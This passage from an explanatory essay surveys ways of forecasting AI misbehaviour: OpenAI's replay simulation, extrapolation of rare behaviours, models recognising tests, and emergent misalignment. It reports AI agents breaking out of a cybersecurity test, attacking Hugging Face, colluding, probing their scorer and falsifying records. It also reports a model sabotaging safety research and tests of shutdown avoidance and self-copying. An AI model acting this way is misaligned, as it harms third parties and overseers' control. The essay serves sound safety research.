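and a lower score is better. A Brier score would hardly distinguish forecasts of 2 and 35 in 100,000, since both are close to zero, but the logarithmic score is sensitive to the ratio between them. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. Its success with lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its failure with fabricated facts, and most of the remaining difference came from calculator hacking.

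The simulation beat the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. OpenAI argues that the large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. That is reasonable, but selecting the cases where rates changed most is bound to make a no-change forecast look bad.

OpenAI tested its own method on its own models, using its own data and grader. To guard against bias, its researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts, the ones in the table, on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The March forecasts did no better than the no-change forecast either. The team also disclosed that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead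 of 267.7. The method had appeared to beat the no-change forecast, but did slightly worse once the team corrected the error.

An independent team would still be useful, partly because a grader that can't recognise a subtle kind of lie will miss it both before and after release, making the forecast look accurate. Outsiders can already run a rougher version of the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

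Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation didn't reproduce the real service closely enough. Williams and colleagues showed this by having GPT-5.4 respond again, inside the simulation, to real conversations it had already answered. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because engineers can improve the copy more easily than they can predict what users will ask next year.

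Copying the service is harder for agents, because they may search websites, edit files and run programs hundreds of times in one task. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the websites and programs, using about 120,000 coding tasks that agents had done for OpenAI's staff. This model had access to the original records and code. When a third model was shown a real and a simulated transcript, it could pick the real one only about half the time. This suggests that the simulation is realistic, but doesn't yet show that its forecasts for agents are right.

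For questions of allegiance, the larger problem is that old conversations contain only what people said to the old model. A buyer who discovers that the new model gives in to flattery will start flattering it, and the replayed conversations won't include that.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a model betrays its user's secrets once in 100,000 conversations. The chance that a test of 10,000 conversations contains no such case is

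(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90,

or about 90 percent. Yet in a million real conversations, the developer should expect ten cases. A test of 10,000 conversations with no failures is therefore only weak reassurance. With 95 percent confidence, it rules out rates above about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 cases in a million.

Larger tests help, but OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to get more information out of a small test.

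Jones and colleagues start from the fact that a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. It may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once, but an ordinary test would record only that the model refused. They instead estimate the chance of the bad answer for every question in the test, which they call the question's elicitation probability. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of questions grows.

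Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a quarter each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 questions should then have an exponent of 2.25, which is a probability of about 1 in 180, and the riskiest of 100,000 should have a probability of about 1 in 50. In general, if *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one question in *n* reaches, the method fits the straight line

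−ln(−ln *Q*(*n*)) = *α* + *β* ln *n*.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest values in the test, because extreme value theory suggests that it should hold only near the top. With so few points, one unusual question can change the forecast a lot.

They tested the method by forecasting whether Claude models would reveal how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time. This standard is generous, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 counts as close even if the truth is 1 in 100. The method underestimated the danger in 34 percent of forecasts, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the questions. Underestimating is the worse mistake because it may lead a developer to release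 an unsafe model.

Another of their experiments tested something closer to allegiance. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different sets of instructions, of the kind a business might write for its assistant. They then used multiple-choice questions to test whether it would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself out of its developer's reach. Forecasts of the highest probability of a disloyal answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. For questions where no instructions in the small test had raised that probability above 50 percent, the average error was 14 points. Developers most need forecasts for those questions, because the small test gives them no warning. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it would do as an agent with real tools.

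Jones and colleagues did not check their forecasts against real use. They simulated deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test, using questions from the same source. Real counterparties look for weaknesses. Suppose one buyer in 100,000 finds by chance a sentence that makes a seller's agent reveal its minimum price. Among a million buyers, that would be ten expected cases, but those who find the sentence can reuse it and tell others, so the number could grow to thousands.

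### Why test results can mislead

Forecasts from tests also assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Half of the prompts began with an extra sentence saying that this was a test of the model's alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's willingness fell by between 5 and 27 points.

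A forecaster can't correct for this by adding 13 points to every test result, because the models also weighed the facts differently. Without the extra sentence, the chance of winning had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the most influence on 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to winning and to public support for the war. Chupilkin found no clear general increase in the weight they gave to civilian deaths.

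The experiment shows that a single sentence can change a measurement a great deal, but it doesn't show that the models were trying to deceive a tester. The sentence was unusually blunt and mentioned human values, so some models may have taken it as a hint about what to consider.

Models can often recognise a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It answered yes for at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from standard tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It answered yes for 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones.

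Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In tests designed to catch scheming or cheating, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a possible test of its alignment in 1 to 27 percent of samples, depending on the type of test, compared with about one in 5,500 real conversations. Replaying real conversations avoids most of this problem, probably its clearest advantage over ordinary tests.

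Even an accurate measurement of a model's behavior can go out of date within days, because companies update their models without renaming them. *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) had AI agents decide whether to give part of their money to a partner. Agents that knew nothing about their partner gave about 60 percent of the time at first and 93 percent a few days later, even though the model name had not changed.

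The direction of an effect was more consistent than its size. In repeated tests, agents continued to give less after a report that their partner had kept an earlier donation. But not every effect lasted. One version of a model reacted strongly to evidence given as a percentage, and another didn't. A forecaster can therefore put more trust in a finding that pressure makes a model more likely to give in than in a finding that it gives in 30 percent of the time, and should record the date of any such figure.

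Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models varied more between weeks under one model than it changed when OpenAI moved to the next model. Some of that weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions.

### A result that few people expected

Both forecasting methods mainly measure behaviour that researchers have already thought to look for. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan et al., 2025) reported behaviour they had not been looking for. A model trained to write code with security holes without telling the user also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

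Before publishing, the researchers described the experiment to other people and asked them to predict the result. One of the researchers, Owain Evans, recalls in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that people did not expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by another group, describes the respondents as experts who found the result highly unexpected. Evans calls it a "little survey", so the evidence is modest. But the researchers collected predictions before revealing the result, which is much better than asking people afterwards whether they were surprised.

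Evans suggests an explanation, though he says nobody fully understands the effect. The text that models learn from contains few characters who would secretly sabotage code but be honest and kind about everything else, so training may push the model towards a more familiar character who is bad in general. One of the group's comparisons supports this. Most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to study it in a security class.

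Anthropic later found a similar effect in a more realistic setting, after a Claude model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers had that model work on real safety research, it tried to sabotage the project. This is closer to disloyalty than most of the misbehaviour in OpenAI's forecasts, since the model worked against the people it was supposed to serve. No outsider had persuaded it to do this, so a forecaster looking only for outside pressure would have missed the danger.

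According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), emergent misalignment appears across many families of models, but researchers still disagree about its cause, and the measured rate depends heavily on which judge scores the answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 models. Someone who had concluded in 2025 that narrow bad training always corrupts a model would have been wrong about most of those 12.

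*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) turns predictions about a model's behavior into probabilities that researchers can score. The forecaster learns how often a model chooses misaligned answers before it is trained on a particular set of 1,000 examples, then estimates the probability that this rate will rise significantly, and by more than it would after harmless training. The comparison matters because even harmless examples can change a model's answers a little.

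### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart during a cybersecurity test. In August, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack, published a list of five things she had been wrong about before the investigation.

She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately and only occasionally saw notes others had left. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. She had also thought the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, but most were trying to learn how the automated scorer would judge them. She also hadn't expected them to put so much effort into falsifying the record of what they had done.

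Cotra was also wrong about how the agents would treat one another. The group could often learn something only if one agent risked failing its own task. Agents pressed each other to accept such sacrifices, and several volunteered. Many helped the others even when it did nothing for their own task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that agents recruited others that were nearing the end of their runs, and that one argued a peer's sacrifice could "save hundreds".

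Cotra had underestimated how far the agents would go and how much their peers would influence them. No outsider was trying to win them over, so a test of how well a single agent resists a hostile stranger would have revealed little about this danger. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task but that it should continue, partly because its peers were doing it. Thresholds may work similarly among agents, although the reasons a model writes down aren't always what caused its behaviour. Peers could also hold an agent back. When one proposed contacting a real person, another objected and the first dropped the idea. Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI what was happening, and none did.

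Whether these agents changed sides is debatable. Most were still trying to score well on the task OpenAI had given them, though by forbidden means. The agents that gave up their assigned task to serve the group came closer to switching.

Cotra wrote her list of mistakes after she knew what had happened, and it leaves out whatever she got right. Her expectations can't be scored because she never attached probabilities to them. Other people were surprised too. Platformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that readers would have dismissed the same events in a story as "too on the nose". According to Axios, the outside team that investigated the incident had six days, covered only a narrow part of it, and relied heavily on AI agents that sometimes missed evidence or made mistakes.

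Cotra has since forecast that by about the end of February 2027 the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a covert, lasting operation inside an AI company. Some readers thought she meant that AI would take over the world by then, which she did not claim. Her forecast will be hard to score because it concerns what agents will be able to do. If no such operation has been found by March, agents may have been unable to set one up, may never have tried, or may have set one up without being discovered.
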